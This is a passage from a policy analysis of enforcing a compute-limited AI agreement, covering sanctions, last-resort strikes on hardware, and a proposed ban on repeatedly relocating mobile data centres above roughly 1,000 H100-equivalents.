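Cutting off supplies and service is less dangerous, but slow. If each chip broke down once a year and one fault in ten required a new part, a pod without spare parts would lose about 10 per cent of its chips in a year. It would lose less than 1 per cent in three weeks, so it could easily finish a 10^24 FLOP training run. Withdrawing software support would affect a connected commercial unit more than a military one designed to work alone.

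Sanctions can penalise a violation even when they come too late to prevent it. The draft lists trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans among the measures states should normally try before more drastic ones. But sanctions work on governments and companies that depend on foreign trade, and because the council needs consensus, it could not act jointly against the United States or China. Each country could still impose its own sanctions.

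As a last resort, the draft would permit cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes against hardware that a state was using to develop superintelligent AI. The attacking state would have to explain its attack publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat had ended. It would be more likely to hit the wrong target if the hardware was in mobile units, because one container looks much like another. An attack on one unit would also warn the owner to move the others.

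None of these responses can undo a finished training run, because the owner can copy the model and send it elsewhere before anyone seizes the chips. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more intrusive monitoring. For a pod that can reach the limit in days or weeks, detecting a violation quickly is therefore much more useful than punishing it severely months later.

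### Banning large mobile units

An agreement could avoid many of these problems by banning mobile units above a certain size. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether each journey was lawful, because any working unit away from a fixed, declared site would be a violation. The 1987 INF treaty took this approach by banning all ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, including those on lorries, so a single missile found after the deadline was enough to prove a breach.

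A ban on repeated moves would probably cost companies little. Most owners of modular data centres have no plans to move them, and those who want computing elsewhere can often get it over a network. A company could still deliver a factory-built unit, install it and relocate it once or twice with approval.

One argument against banning transportable data centres is that they are hard to define. Almost any data centre consists of racks that a lorry can carry, so a ban would have to depend on how often the owner moves the hardware, not on whether it came in a container. A ban also wouldn't stop a state from hiding racks in an ordinary building.

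Armies are the biggest political obstacle because they want computing near the front, and a total ban on mobile data centres might keep the most important countries out of the agreement. Disaster services and remote mines also have legitimate uses for mobile computing.

A ban on repeatedly moving more than about 1,000 H100-equivalents seems a reasonable compromise if the training limit is as low as 10^24 FLOP. It would cover a B300 pod, which could reach that limit in about nine days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The 73-unit military container would need about 160 days, which leaves time for notices, sealed records and occasional inspections. If governments chose a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a single pod would need about 25 years, and a ban would be hard to justify.
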